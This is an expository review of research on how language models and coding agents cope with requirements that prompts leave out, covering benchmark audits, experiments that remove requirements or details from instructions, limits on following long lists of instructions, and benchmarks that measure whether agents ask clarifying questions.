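They counted these faults by task, not by run. The closest figure for runs comes from comparing the two versions. In the cheaper one, 1,863 runs failed a test, but about 950 of those had passed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. The 950 runs are in addition to the 1,545, but some may have real faults that the full audit missed.

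In two closely examined tasks, every audited run disagreed with the reference solution. One task adds a flag that shows whether a log window is following the newest entry. When the window is empty and automatic scrolling is off, the flag could be true, because the view is at the end, or false, because new entries will not move the view. All 30 runs set it to true, while the reference solution set it to false. In the other task, a server counts as recovered after a set number of successful checks, which is two in the test. After the second check, all seven runs reported a count of two, but the reference solution had already reset its counter and reported zero. In both tasks, either choice is sensible, and one more sentence in the prompt would have made clear which was expected.

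The rule is less convincing when most models make the same mistake. Suppose four of six models write a backup script that deletes the only remaining backup. Any competent administrator would know not to do this, but under the rule the request would be at fault. Yao and colleagues concede that skipping a requirement does not prove it was ambiguous. Training often doesn't reward behavior that no test checks, and harness instructions often call for agents to change as little as possible. Models may also share a misreading, as Richter and Papadakis found with repeated samples. The share of failures attributed to a prompt can even change when a new generation of models arrives, although the prompt is the same.

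### Two opposite errors

A checker can reject a reasonable guess, as with the scikit-learn warning, or accept a run that ignored a requirement, as with the Navidrome column. In a study of unstated requirements, the first error makes the guess rate too low and the second makes it too high.

The two are of similar size on SWE-bench Verified. If every solution that passed the loosened tests were correct, the typical top submission in Aggarwal and Hu's study would gain 45 of the 500 tasks, or 9 percentage points. Yao and colleagues' audit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 6 points. These figures come from different submissions, so subtracting one from the other would not be meaningful, but they suggest that a benchmark's average score can be roughly right even if many of its individual pass/fail results are wrong.

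Loosening an overly strict test can make it too permissive. Aggarwal and Hu found that the loosened test for one task from the code checker Pylint accepted any absolute path that named the program. A correct solution passed, but so would one that returned `/tmp/pylint`, though nothing in the issue justifies that path.

### Whether benchmarks create the gap

Much of what these audits measure may be a flaw in the benchmarks that has little bearing on what users leave out. OpenAI points out that people wrote the issues and pull requests for each other, often during long exchanges. The person who wrote an issue never meant it to be a complete instruction, but SWE-bench gives the agent only that first message, doesn't let it ask questions, and grades it on what the conversation eventually produced.

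The faults that OpenAI found in February 2026 support this objection. A user who wants type hints in a diagram would not reject the result because a helper function has the wrong name, so the name is not a requirement in the sense used here. The benchmark's builders separated one SymPy bug from two others, so the person who reported it did not forget to mention them. Narrow tests and missing functions together account for 54 of the 59.4 percentage points, and few of these faults are omissions by a user.

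Repairs to SWE-Bench Pro support the same conclusion. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that the main fault in 141 of the benchmark's 731 tasks was a test for something the instruction did not mention. They repaired 119 of these, mostly with short additions such as an exact value or the order of a list, and discarded 22. One task involved a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program could not read an application's name, it had to use the folder's name, and the test expected "Sample" where agents wrote "Sample.app". No agent solved the task until the instruction mentioned removing ".app", after which all five that tried it succeeded. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the whole revised benchmark, which also had many other repairs.

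The objection is weaker against the 38.3 percent of issues that the developers called underspecified in 2024. They judged whether the text made clear what a solution should do, which doesn't depend on the tests. But they had to treat the opening of a conversation as the whole conversation, so the figure probably overstates how often an agent would be stuck if it could ask the user questions.

DeepSWE is better evidence that even carefully written prompts leave things out. Its prompts were written from scratch as complete instructions, yet about a quarter of them omit something that the reference solution does and most models do not. It is less clear whether users would care about these omissions. For example, some would want the recovery counter to show two, others would want it to show zero, and many would never look at it.

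The shares of unfair tests are therefore poor estimates of how much users leave out. The repaired benchmarks are no better, because a fair benchmark has to state whatever it tests. Suppose the backup request were a task with a test that checks whether the newest backup survives. An auditor who thought this unfair would either delete the test or add "keep the newest backup" to the request. After either change, the benchmark could no longer show whether an agent would have kept the file without being told. Claude Opus 5's 99.4 percent shows how well it works from instructions that engineers have completed, which is why some researchers have since taken information back out of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

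## Counting the requirements a prompt leaves out (2025)

Researchers can run a model on the same inputs with and without a requirement in the prompt to find out whether it would meet the requirement without being told. Yang and colleagues did this for 60 requirements in May 2025. They studied prompts that companies write once and apply to thousands of customers' messages. These prompts must work on inputs their developers have never seen, whereas a single user can ask again if the first reply is poor.

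### Sixty requirements, each stated half the time

The three tasks were explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice, and writing product descriptions for an online shop. For each task, Yang and colleagues used 200 inputs from existing datasets and reserved 100 of them for the final measurements.

Each task also had its own list of 20 requirements, drawn from published prompts, brainstorming and models' mistakes. For example, a product description must be in English, travel advice should warn about weather that could disrupt the plans, and a code explanation should not exceed 500 words.

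A prompt consisted of a one-line description of the task and a list of ten requirements. Yang and colleagues shuffled the 20 requirements, then moved the selection along by one for each new prompt:

| Prompt | Requirements stated | Requirements left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 11–20 |
| 2 | 2–11 | 12–20 and 1 |
| 3 | 3–12 | 13–20 and 1–2 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | 20 and 1–9 | 10–19 |

Each requirement therefore appears in 10 of the 20 prompts. All the prompts have the same number of requirements, so differences in length can't explain why models meet stated requirements more often than unstated ones.

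For each requirement, the model o3-mini wrote a checker, which was either a short program or a step-by-step plan for judging an output. GPT-4.1-mini carried out the plans. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts, split about evenly between passes and failures where possible, and agreed with 95.6 percent of them.

That is accurate enough for comparing averages, but less so for deciding whether a model meets a requirement 98 percent of the time, the threshold that Yang and colleagues used. If a checker wrongly fails three good outputs in a hundred, a requirement that the model always meets will miss the threshold. Checkers can also pass bad outputs. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once. A judging model rated 66 percent of the answers as following all ten, while a program that checked the same thing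 passed only 21 percent. The checker discussed here judges one requirement at a time, which is easier.

### How often models guessed right

Yang and colleagues gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini. On average, the share of outputs that met a requirement was 22.6 percentage points lower when the prompt did not state it. The largest drop was 93.1 points.

The paper's best-known figure, 41.1 percent, is the share of cases in which at least 98 percent of the outputs met a requirement that the prompt left out. A case is one requirement missing from one prompt, tested on one model. There were 1,800 cases, because each of the 60 requirements was missing from ten prompts and every prompt was run on three models.

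The average success rate was much higher than this guess rate, because a requirement that a model meets in 97 percent of its outputs does not count as guessed. When Yang and colleagues repeated the study on health advice and lesson plans, models met unstated requirements in 59.5 percent of outputs on average, but the guess rate was 25.1 percent. For the original tasks, the average was probably between 57 and 76 percent, judging from how often models met stated requirements.

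The strict threshold makes sense for a company, because a travel service that omits visa rules from 5 percent of its replies will eventually strand someone at an airport. The average is more informative for someone planning a single trip.

Guess rates varied widely by kind of requirement:

| Requirements | Number | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to every output | 36 | 53.2% |
| Apply only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
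| About format | 5 | 70.7% |
| About content | 45 | 39.9% |
| About style | 10 | 32.0% |
| From published prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |
| All | 60 | 41.1% |

The format rate is based on only five requirements, such as starting with a summary or avoiding special characters. The conditional rate is probably too high, because the checkers counted a requirement as met whenever its condition did not apply. For example, a model that ignored the weather would pass on any trip where the weather didn't matter.

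The rate for published prompts suggests that developers spend much of their prompts on things models do anyway, such as writing in English. Only three of the 21 requirements from those prompts were conditional. The other 39 are more like what real prompts omit, since they came from asking what the published prompts had missed. Their combined guess rate was about 28 percent, but even that rate is hard to generalize from, because more than half of the 39 came from models' mistakes.

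One annotator's vote was enough to keep a requirement, so some of the failures would not have bothered most users. For example, a family planning a beach holiday would hardly mind if the required section on safety for solo travelers were missing.

Stronger models guessed somewhat better, with a rate of 44.7 percent for o3-mini and about 37 percent for Llama 3.3. But for 21 of the 60 requirements, no combination of model and prompt reached the threshold.

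### Changes of prompt and model

Success on an unstated requirement also depended on what else was in the prompt. The success rate for an unstated requirement varied across prompts with an average standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. The prompts differed only in which requirements they stated, so stating one requirement could change how a model handled another that the prompt never mentioned. When Yang and colleagues set aside requirements that conflicted with each other, the variation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed at 7 or 8 for unstated ones.

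Updating the model had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three of Llama 3. Success on unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9 percent of comparisons, almost twice the share for stated ones. Product descriptions from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. The 5.9 percent figure includes only falls, so it doesn't show whether updates made models worse overall at guessing unstated requirements.

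A developer may not notice such a fall. Suppose a requirement applies to a share $p_r$ of inputs, the model violates it in a share $p_v$ of those, and a person reading the output notices a violation with probability $p_n$. To have a 95 percent chance of spotting at least one violation, the developer must read

$$N = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - p_r\,p_v\,p_n)}$$

outputs. If one trip in five needs a visa, the model forgets to mention it half the time, and the developer never overlooks the omission, $N$ is 29. If the developer overlooks half the omissions, it is 59. Few people read that many outputs after every change to a prompt.

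### Stating everything

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met requirements less often when a prompt stated many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of writing every requirement down. When a prompt stated just one, the models met it in 98.7 percent of outputs on average. With 19, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3.

If an output misses each requirement 15 percent of the time and the misses are independent, it meets all 19 requirements with probability $0.85^{19}$, or about 5 percent. If it met each requirement 98.7 percent of the time, that probability would be 78 percent.

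Success fell by more than 5 points for over a third of the requirements when the prompt stated 19 of them, and it nearly disappeared for a few. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples in code explanations fell by 81.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute most such losses to the models' limited ability to follow long lists.

But some of the problem came from the lists themselves. In 11.4 percent of pairs, stating one requirement lowered success on the other by more than 5 points. For example, asking for a description of error handling made code explanations less accessible to beginners. The 500-word limit also left less room to meet the other requirements. Each annotator could choose at most ten requirements as important, so a prompt with 19 included more than any one annotator had chosen.

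Kutomanov argues that studies of this kind don't separate the effect of adding instructions from the effect of making the task harder. To separate them, Kutomanov asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, so that following one rule never made another harder to follow. This small, older model could follow about 37 such rules with 95 percent success. The task is too different from writing travel advice for the result to be conclusive, but it suggests that competition between requirements caused much of the loss at 19 requirements.

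The loss is also not a reason for developers to state fewer requirements, because models usually do even worse on the ones left out. Suppose a prompt states ten of 20 requirements, and success on the other ten is 22.6 percentage points lower. Even if the model meets the stated ten as often together as it would individually, its average over all 20 is only about 87 percent. So stating 19 was probably about as good for GPT-4o as stating an arbitrary ten. Leaving requirements out can help only if someone chooses the right ones to omit.

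### Long lists and newer models

Yang and colleagues' July 2026 version adds Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and reports the same pattern. It gives no guess rates for 2026 models. Other researchers have tested how well newer models follow many stated requirements, and the results depend heavily on the requirements.

Models can now easily include particular words when asked. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. With all 500, the best model included 68 percent. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, repeated the test in May 2026. It reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of 5,000. Arize cautions that these results may not apply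 to other kinds of instruction.

A much less encouraging result came in July. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs and a fixed closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of essays with 10 rules, 75 percent with 20, 24 percent with 40, and in none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2 percent of essays, and laying the rules out differently did not help.

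These results differ partly because Arize counted the share of words included, while Eliav counted only essays that followed every rule. If misses are independent, a model that follows all 40 rules in 24 percent of essays follows about 96 percent of the rules overall. Eliav's models also had to fit the required words into a fixed length, but the business reports had no length limit.

Models still struggle with far fewer requirements when these involve counting or keeping track. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) combined up to 12 requirements from a set of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met every requirement in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven requirements. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer. With each added requirement,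 the success rate for requirements about structure fell by twice as large a share of its original value as the rate for requirements about words.

Failures were nearly independent, so no combination of requirements avoided the collapse. Having the model plan its answer first did not consistently help, but having it check and revise its answer raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven requirements to eight.

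Vasileva's requirements resemble word puzzles, and models given just one met it only 71 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for the requirements Yang and colleagues collected. The limit of seven would therefore be too low for most company prompts, but these prompts still contain enough requirements for the problem to arise. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a collection of instructions from real agent applications, the instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. Models did worse as instructions grew longer or contained more requirements, and Kutomanov reports that the best model followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions completely.

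### Choosing what to leave out

If a model already meets some requirements by default, a developer could leave those out and keep the prompt short. Yang and colleagues automated this choice for Llama 3.3, starting from prompts with 19 requirements. They described each possible prompt by a list of ones and zeros, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_{19})$, where $r_i$ is 1 if the prompt states requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to find

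$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^{19}} f(r)$$

where $f(r)$ is the average success rate over all the requirements, stated or not.

There are 524,288 possible prompts, too many to try them all. The search tests a few on 30 training inputs, finds which choices are more common in the high-scoring prompts than in the low-scoring ones, and uses that to pick the next prompt. It could try only nine prompts in all.

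Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, using the checkers' average score as feedback. The rewritten prompts grouped related requirements, merged some and occasionally dropped others.

| Prompt | Code explanations | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Best subset found | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
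| Rewritten | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |

Choosing a subset raised success by 3.8 points on average and cut the prompts to about half their length. Rewriting raised success by 5.8 points. The 4.8 percent gain in the study's summary is the average of the two methods, so it overstates the gain from omission alone.

Most of the gain from omitting requirements came from product descriptions. On travel advice the gain was only 0.7 points, well within the variation between prompts. The product list contained several requirements that are hard to meet together, such as being easy to skim without using Markdown, the usual markup for headings and bullet points. Dropping a few of these may have helped more than shortening the list.

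The search tended to drop requirements that models meet by default. It removed 77 percent of format requirements, compared with 53 percent of all requirements. When Yang and colleagues repeated the search with different training inputs for the code task, the two subsets overlapped by about 75 percent, which is fairly consistent for a search with nine attempts.

They also tried both methods on a published prompt with 25 rules for building websites, using an agent that ran on a small Qwen model. The agent met 44.1 percent of the rules with the full prompt, 47.4 percent with a subset that had 72 percent less text, and 53.5 percent with a rewritten version. This was one prompt and one model, but long lists of coding rules are common, and the agent missed more than half of the rules in this one when given the full prompt.

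Leaving requirements out on purpose has two drawbacks. A model's compliance with an omitted requirement is less stable, so a subset that works now may fail after the next model update. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep testing the full list, including the requirements left out of the prompt. The score also weights every requirement equally, so a search could raise the average by dropping the visa warning to make room for a livelier tone.

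### When vaguer descriptions give better code

Leaving out a requirement sometimes improves results, even when nobody chooses which one to omit. In April 2026 Akli and colleagues compared programs that ten models wrote from original and edited problem descriptions. The edits removed one requirement, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing errors. The descriptions came from HumanEval's 164 short problems and 1,055 of the longer, more detailed ones in LiveCodeBench.

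Removing a requirement lowered the share of HumanEval problems solved by 11.8 points on average, but the share for LiveCodeBench by only 0.9. Behind that small change, many programs went from wrong to right and somewhat more from right to wrong. The totals for all ten models are:

| Benchmark | Edit | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Requirement removed | 47 | 240 |
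| HumanEval | Vaguer words | 79 | 195 |
| LiveCodeBench | Requirement removed | 294 | 387 |
| LiveCodeBench | Vaguer words | 411 | 430 |
| LiveCodeBench | Typing errors | 296 | 338 |

One of the improvements was on a problem of finding the shortest distance needed to visit every city in a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between any two cities. From the original description, the model wrote a program that subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. After the editors removed a line limiting each road's length to $10^9$, the model wrote a correct program. Akli and colleagues think the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had led the model to a memorized shortcut that did not fit the problem.

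They examined all 54 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 that improved after a requirement was removed. They concluded that the deleted line had led the model to read its input in the wrong format in 21 cases, had suggested the wrong method in 19, as with the roads, and had encouraged an optimization that contained a bug in nine. Vaguer words seemed to help in a similar way. One problem involved exchanging the currencies of a series of countries, and a model worked through them in the wrong order until the editors replaced "currency" with "resource".

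Akli and colleagues inferred these causes by comparing pairs of descriptions and programs, and did not run a further experiment to confirm them. They also summarize the LiveCodeBench results for removal as 0.89 improvements for every deterioration. That figure averages the ten models' ratios. StarCoder2 raises the average because it improved twice as often as it got worse, although it solved only 7 percent of the problems. Dividing the total improvements by the total deteriorations gives 0.76. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the ten, had 65 improvements and 105 deteriorations.

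The typing errors change a prompt without removing information. On LiveCodeBench they produced 296 improvements, about the same number as removing a requirement, but removal caused about 50 more deteriorations. Most of the improvements may therefore have come from any change to the text, which leads a model to write a different program that is occasionally right by chance.

The overlap between models supports this for removal. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, about 31 problems would have improved for two or more models, and 27 did. With vaguer words, chance would have produced about 58 such problems, and there were 69, so a few descriptions may have contained misleading words. But a developer who suspects this can reword the description and keep every requirement.

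## Removing information from agents' tasks (2025 and 2026)

Researchers can measure how a missing detail affects an agent's performance by deleting it from a complete instruction and keeping the original tests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary without the important details. Six models then worked from the original, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the original and could answer questions. Requiring the agents to ask questions raised the number of issues they solved by up to 74 percent over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its performance on the originals, solving 89 percent as many issues.

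Laban and Hayashi withheld details only temporarily, revealing 600 instructions piece by piece in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93 percent of the time from the complete instruction and 46 percent when the pieces came one by one. It scored 86.5 percent when all the pieces came as a list in a single message, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Averaged over models and tasks, scores fell by 39 percent in relative terms. The models' better runs were only 16 percent worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

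Part of this loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting those replies from the conversation partly restored performance on the math problems. *Found in Conversation* (2026) still measured a drop of at least 31 percent, but further training recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss. Developers can therefore train much of this weakness away, at least on short tasks.

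The GitHub summaries leave out more than people ordinarily do through carelessness. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to write summaries from which an agent could not solve the issue. Agents working from the original issues also received the developers' later discussion. The researchers found that issues annotators had called underspecified contained more code, error messages and other specifics than the summaries did.

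Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) made smaller cuts, using GPT-5 to remove one to three kinds of information from each issue, such as error messages or the steps to reproduce a bug. Seed OSS 36B, an open model much weaker than the best ones, solved 43.8 percent of the issues before the cuts and 23.7 percent after.

### Choosing what to delete

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) checks whether an agent can do without a particular detail, which neither GitHub study did. It uses tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks, TheAgentCompany and MCP-Atlas. TheAgentCompany consists of office work at a simulated software company, and MCP-Atlas tests how well agents choose and use tools on real servers.

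Gemini 3 Flash first read each complete instruction and marked segments, short pieces of information such as a file name or a limit. It sorted them into four kinds: the goal, constraints on how to reach it, inputs such as files, and background context. It then gave each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail. Guessability is 1 if the value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could find it by looking around, and 0 if someone has to supply it. The two scores give a priority:

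$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

For a complete version of the backup request, the scores might be:

| Segment | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "older than 90 days" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "in the archive folder" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "keep the newest backup" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "put a blank line after each log entry" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the newest backup matters as much as the age limit, but its priority is zero because the agent should infer it.

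Pu and colleagues then had the model create variants of the task by deleting one or two segments at a time. Some of the results read strangely. For example, an instruction to center all the values in a spreadsheet horizontally became an instruction to make sure that they "are in their cells". An agent can tell that something is missing from a sentence like that, but often can't when an ordinary user leaves something out.

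Finally, an agent attempted each variant three times. The benchmark's checker tests several parts of a result separately, so Pu and colleagues could see whether the runs had failed or succeeded in the same way. The 233 variants from TheAgentCompany fell into four classes:

| Class | What the three runs did | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All failed | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one succeeded, but the results differed | 54 |
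| Benign | All succeeded | 15 |
| New task | All failed in the same way, having done what the shortened instruction asked | 18 |

A language model decided which failures belonged in the last class. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes a different but valid request if the ages are deleted. They dropped such variants because the agent has done the task it was given. But someone who wanted only that age group and forgot to say so would still get the wrong list, and nothing in the request would alert the agent. Dropping these variants therefore removes some of the omissions that are hardest to notice.

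### Why the shares are not everyday frequencies

Agents always failed on 63 percent of the 233 variants and reliably filled in the missing information in only 6 percent. The procedure favors removing details that are critical and hard to guess, whereas people tend to leave out what they expect the reader to know, so these rates don't show how often agents can manage without a detail that a user has left out.

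Many of the failures also had little to do with the deletion. The variants came from 13 tasks, including four that no reference model had fully solved even with the complete instruction. Any variant of those four was likely to count as outcome-critical, whatever was deleted. Pu and colleagues kept 40 outcome-critical variants. Gemini 3 Flash, the agent in these trials, had solved the original task with its complete instruction for only 63 percent of them.

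When the model replaced a segment with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it, the number of outcome-critical variants rose from 146 to 173. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas it may notice the gap left by a deletion. Real requests probably contain many such phrases, so replacing segments may be more realistic than deleting them.

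The final collection is even weaker evidence about frequency, because Pu and colleagues chose its mix of variants in advance. For MCP-Atlas, they aimed for 50 outcome-critical variants, 30 divergent and 20 benign. The three benchmarks together have 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

The mix largely determines the scores. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 percent of the outcome-critical variants, 73 percent of the divergent ones and 90 percent of the benign ones, which gives

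$$0.5 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 73 + 0.2 \times 90 \approx 47$$

percent overall. If the three classes had been as common as they were among the TheAgentCompany candidates, leaving out the new tasks, the same model would have scored about 34 percent. A collection of benign variants alone would have given 90.

### How much agents lost, and how much they recovered by asking

Pu and colleagues also let agents ask a simulated user questions. GPT-4.1 played the user and was given the complete instruction and the list of missing parts. The table shows pass@3 (the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs) and how often agents asked questions when they were allowed to.

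| Benchmark and model | Complete instruction | Information removed | Removed, but able to ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
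| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost. The conditions were favorable because the simulated user was always available and gave exact values. The agents' instructions also warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. Few users would think to add such instructions, so agents probably ask less often in ordinary use.

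When the agents could ask questions, they did better with two segments missing than with one. Opus 4.5 solved 74 percent of the variants with one segment missing and 81 percent of those with two. When it could not ask, it solved 61 and 39 percent. Two missing segments may have been easier to notice than one.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 still solved 79 percent of the variants after the deletions, and being able to ask questions did not improve its success rate. It rarely asked any, despite the warning. A programming agent can often recover a missing detail from the surrounding code, and Sonnet 4.5 seems to have relied on this. But even when it could ask, its success rate was 17 points lower than with the complete instructions, so it still lacked information it could have asked for.

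GPT-5.2's fall from 88 to 69 percent on this benchmark measures very little. It solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69, probably because Pu and colleagues had used GPT-5.2's own runs to sort the variants. If so, its score follows from the mix they chose. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent of the same 31 variants without asking anything. "Outcome-critical" therefore describes a particular model's runs on a task, and a different model may find the missing information or guess it.

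Asking helped less on TheAgentCompany. Averaged over the five models, success fell from 66 to 30 percent when information was removed, and recovered only to 37 percent when agents could ask for it. These tasks are hard even with complete instructions, so an agent that obtained the missing detail could easily fail for another reason.

### How much of the fall is selection

The perfect scores on MCP-Atlas come from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved it in at least one of three runs. Some of those successes were lucky. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of its runs has a 49 percent chance of solving it at least once in three runs, and still only a 49 percent chance of doing so again in three more. The three models would therefore have scored below 100 in three more runs even if no information had been deleted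 from the tasks.

Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used to choose these tasks, so their scores on the complete instructions don't have this bias. Their scores fell by 48 and 49 points, compared with 53 to 58 for the three models that were used. If those three would also have scored about 90 percent on a second attempt, around 10 points of their fall came from selection and the rest from the missing information.

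SWE-Bench Pro provides a rough check on the estimate for MCP-Atlas. Its tasks were limited to ones that GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had solved, yet the scores reported for these models on the complete instructions are 88, 96 and 93 percent. These scores presumably come from a second set of runs. If so, repeating the tasks lowered scores by 4 to 12 points, which is consistent with the estimate.

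So most of the fall is real for the variants in the collection. This doesn't show how well those variants represent what users leave out, and the chosen mix of classes affects the scores much more than the choice of tasks does.

### Which omissions do the most damage

Success depended on the kind of information removed, although the samples are small. On MCP-Atlas, the five models solved 75 to 92 percent of the dozen or so variants that lacked background context, compared with 31 to 49 percent of those that lacked a goal, a constraint or an input. On SWE-Bench Pro, success was lowest when the goal was missing, at 57 to 64 percent. When an input was missing, such as which file to work on, success was 78 to 91 percent, perhaps because agents can find files themselves.

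Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw something similar when agents asked their simulated user which files to change. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13 percent of the issues where it got this information and 5 percent of the others. Sonnet 4 solved 67 percent and 61 percent. The agents chose when to ask, so each comparison is between different issues, but the results suggest that stronger models have less need to be told what the files already contain. Qwen 3 Coder often asked which files to change and then searched the project anyway.

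The April 2026 study tried to rank six kinds of information by how strongly their presence predicted success. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure ranked first, with nearly twice the weight of details about how to implement the fix. Descriptions of the desired behavior ranked further down. The margins of error overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as only a trend. The order is still plausible, because an error message often names the file that contains the fault.

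### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may have no reason to ask a question until it has started the task. For example, a request for a list of restaurants with a high overall rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names. In April 2026, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues built tasks around such gaps in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

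Annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, 1,131 in all. Half of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions by writing database queries in SQL. In 42 percent of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests, and in 22 percent two statements contradict each other, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

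Elfeki and colleagues tested whether finding the gaps depends on exploration by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks without access to the databases. It asked about 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 63 percent when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the instruction itself.

The agents could question a simulated person. Llama 3.3 70B compared each question with the list of gaps. If the question concerned one of them, the agent received the answer. Otherwise, it received only the words "irrelevant question". This makes scoring consistent, but real users are less rigid and would often guess what the agent needed from a slightly misdirected question.

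An agent that asked about everything would eventually cover every gap, so counting gaps alone would reward pestering the user. Elfeki and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

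Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent. The ordinary average of the two would be 44 percent. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80 percent. An agent that asks only one question, and resolves a gap with it, has perfect precision but a recall of 20 percent, so it scores 33 percent.

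The formula counts all questions as equally burdensome and all gaps as equally serious. In the backup example, a question about the log's file name would count as much as one about the age limit.

### Full information against deciding to ask

Elfeki and colleagues compared agents that received all the missing information at the start with agents that had to decide whether to ask for it. The figures are again pass@3.

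| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must decide | Software, full information | Software, must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

The drop is much larger than in LHAW because the HiL-Bench tasks were built to be impossible without asking. The benchmark includes a task only if models without access to the simulated person solved it at most 5 percent of the time, so the guess rate is close to zero by design. HiL-Bench therefore tests whether agents notice a gap they can't fill. It doesn't measure how often they would fill an ordinary gap correctly.

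A task also counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap, so the score doesn't reflect partial success. On SQL, Opus 4.6 had a recall of 62 percent and a precision of about 62 percent. An agent that resolves each of four gaps with a probability of 0.62 will resolve all four in 15 percent of runs, if the gaps are independent. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is then 38 percent, which is what Opus 4.6 scored. The exact match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives about 1 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 17 percent. Still, an agent's score can fall from 91 to 38 percent even if it resolves most of the gaps.

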